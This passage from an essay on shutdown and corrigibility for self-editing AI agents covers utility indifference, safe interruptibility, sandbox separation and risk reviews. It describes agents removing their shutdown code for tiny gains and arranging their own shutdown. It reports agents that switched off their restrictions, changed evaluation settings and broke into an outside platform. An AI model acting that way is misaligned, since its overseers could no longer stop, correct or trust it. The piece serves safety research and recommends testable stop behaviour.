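$$U = \begin{cases} U_N & \text{if nobody presses the button} \\ U_S + f(a) & \text{if somebody does} \end{cases}$$

$$f(a) = \mathbb{E}[U_N \mid \text{no press}, a] - \mathbb{E}[U_S \mid \text{press}, a]$$

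The correction $f(a)$ gives the agent the same expected utility whether or not the button is pressed, whatever the agent does first. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will shut down when it sees the press, and that it would not give up any $U_N$ to change the chance of a press.

But the method fails the fourth requirement, which matters most for an agent that edits itself. Suppose the agent is rewriting its main loop. Normal work is worth 10 if it keeps the code that responds to the button, and 10.01 if it leaves that code out, because the loop then runs slightly faster. If the button is pressed, $U_S$ gives 0 to a version that stops and −1,000 to one that does not.

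| | Keep the shutdown code | Leave it out |
|---|---|---|
| No press: $U_N$ | 10 | 10.01 |
| Press: $U_S$ | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction $f(a)$ | 10 | 1,010.01 |
| Press: total | 10 | 10.01 |

The correction cancels the penalty completely, so the agent drops the shutdown code to gain 0.01. Soares and colleagues prove that it would do so for any gain, no matter how large the harm. Armstrong's original version avoids this failure but makes the agent act as if it held false beliefs, so it may accept bad gambles.

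The correction also has a subtler fault. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects an average of 5 if it only watches the coin. If it builds a device that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only on heads, and the correction then makes both cases worth 10. The agent therefore has a reason to arrange its own shutdown after bad luck, which breaks the third requirement. Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix this, but they had no solution that met all five requirements.

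The ticket-repair agent does not maximise an explicit utility function and may stop whenever an engineer asks, which is a good reason not to treat the theorems as predictions about its behavior. But it could still lose its shutdown code, even if it has no goals of its own. If a gate measures speed and repairs but never tests whether a version stops, it will accept a version that performs slightly better but can no longer stop.

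The gate can avoid this by sending a stop command to every new version at several points in a ticket and rejecting any version that leaves a process running, whatever its score. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent told to preserve its shutdown behavior at all costs might use enormous resources rechecking it. A test in the gate avoids this problem because engineers decide how long it runs.

### Safe interruptibility: learning that ignores the interruptions

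An agent may also learn to avoid interruptions because they lower its rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a robot that can sort boxes indoors or earn more reward by fetching boxes from outside. When it rains, a person switches the robot off and carries it in. If the robot counts the lost reward against going out, it may learn to stay indoors even in fine weather. The paper calls an agent safely interruptible if, in the long run, it learns to behave as it would if nobody ever interrupted it.

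Whether this happens can depend on a small detail of the learning method. Two common methods keep an estimate $Q(s, a)$ of how much reward will follow action $a$ in situation $s$. After each step, they move this estimate towards a target. If $r$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ the next situation and $\gamma$ the weight given to later rewards, the targets are

$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{Sarsa: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a'_{\text{taken}})$$

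Q-learning updates its estimates using the best action available next, even if an interruption forced the agent to do something else. Sarsa uses the action that followed, so frequent interruptions lower its estimates. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is already safely interruptible and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too. They extend the result to a very broad class of environments, but only for an idealised agent that no real computer could run.

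The proofs describe behavior after unlimited learning and require that the agent keep getting enough uninterrupted chances to explore. Safe interruptibility also gives an agent no reason to repair a broken stop button or build one into its successor. It removes one way of learning to resist interruption, which is much less than the five requirements of corrigibility demand.

Critics could also object that an interruption often carries information. The ticket-repair agent should learn from being stopped by the supervisor after an hour stuck, but not from being paused while an engineer installs a new disk. The records that guide the nightly edits should therefore give the reason for every stop. The gate can then count a hung ticket as a failure and leave tickets lost to maintenance out of the score. If maintenance losses counted, versions that somehow had fewer of them would score better, and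 the system would select versions that avoid the engineers.

### How long separation can be enough

There is some evidence that self-improving systems and other agents interfere with their own restrictions. *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)* (Zelikman et al., 2023) reported that early self-improving code sometimes switched off its own restrictions. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), the company's agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026. Neither case establishes that an agent wanted to avoid being stopped, since both could have come from pursuing a task or a score. But a core gives little protection if it works only against agents with harmless motives.

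In the same month, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that many security practitioners blamed the company for neglecting basic precautions, while AI safety researchers mostly saw a failure of alignment, meaning that the agents' aims did not match what people intended. Kapoor and Narayanan agree with the practitioners that known methods would have prevented the break-in. They expect further investment in controlling agents to bring more benefit than further investment in aligning them, but they do not consider the control of more capable agents a solved problem.

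Soares and colleagues are more sceptical of relying on restraining the agent. They think it unwise to build "a system that wants to resist its creators but cannot", because a sufficiently intelligent agent might find gaps that its makers missed. This is a good argument against treating separation as a substitute for corrigibility, but a weak one against using separation now. Nobody has a corrigible design to put in its place, and most known failures of self-editing agents are ordinary mistakes that a separate supervisor can contain.

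The developers of hyperagents used this kind of separation. They ran the agents' code in containers with no general access to outside networks, limited its time, memory and computing power, and logged every prompt, tool call and code change. But they warn that such safeguards "may become increasingly strained or infeasible" as self-improving systems grow more capable. Part of their concern is that agents may change faster than people can audit them. The ticket-repair firm's three-day trials slow its agent down, but a research group or company racing to improve its agents would find such a limit much harder to accept. The developers also call letting hyperagents modify their own evaluation process a promising direction, which would give agents access to the part of the system that most designers protect.

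A review by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, gives a further reason for caution. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's own models, not self-editing agents in particular, but it relies partly on similar safeguards, including sandboxes, monitoring and review of code changes. It argues that catastrophic harm from misaligned models is unlikely, and its first claim is that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but attributed this more to the models' limited capabilities than to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their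 review was brief and drew only on the company's internal version of the report.

If the risk is low mainly because the model's capability is limited, it may not stay low when the model changes. Anthropic lists the possibility of sudden changes in capability among the limitations of its assessment. A firm that moves its agent to a stronger model should treat its earlier evidence about the core as out of date, even if the scaffolding is identical. It should repeat the supervisor's fault tests, check again which accounts and tools the agent can reach, and keep self-editing switched off until both are finished.
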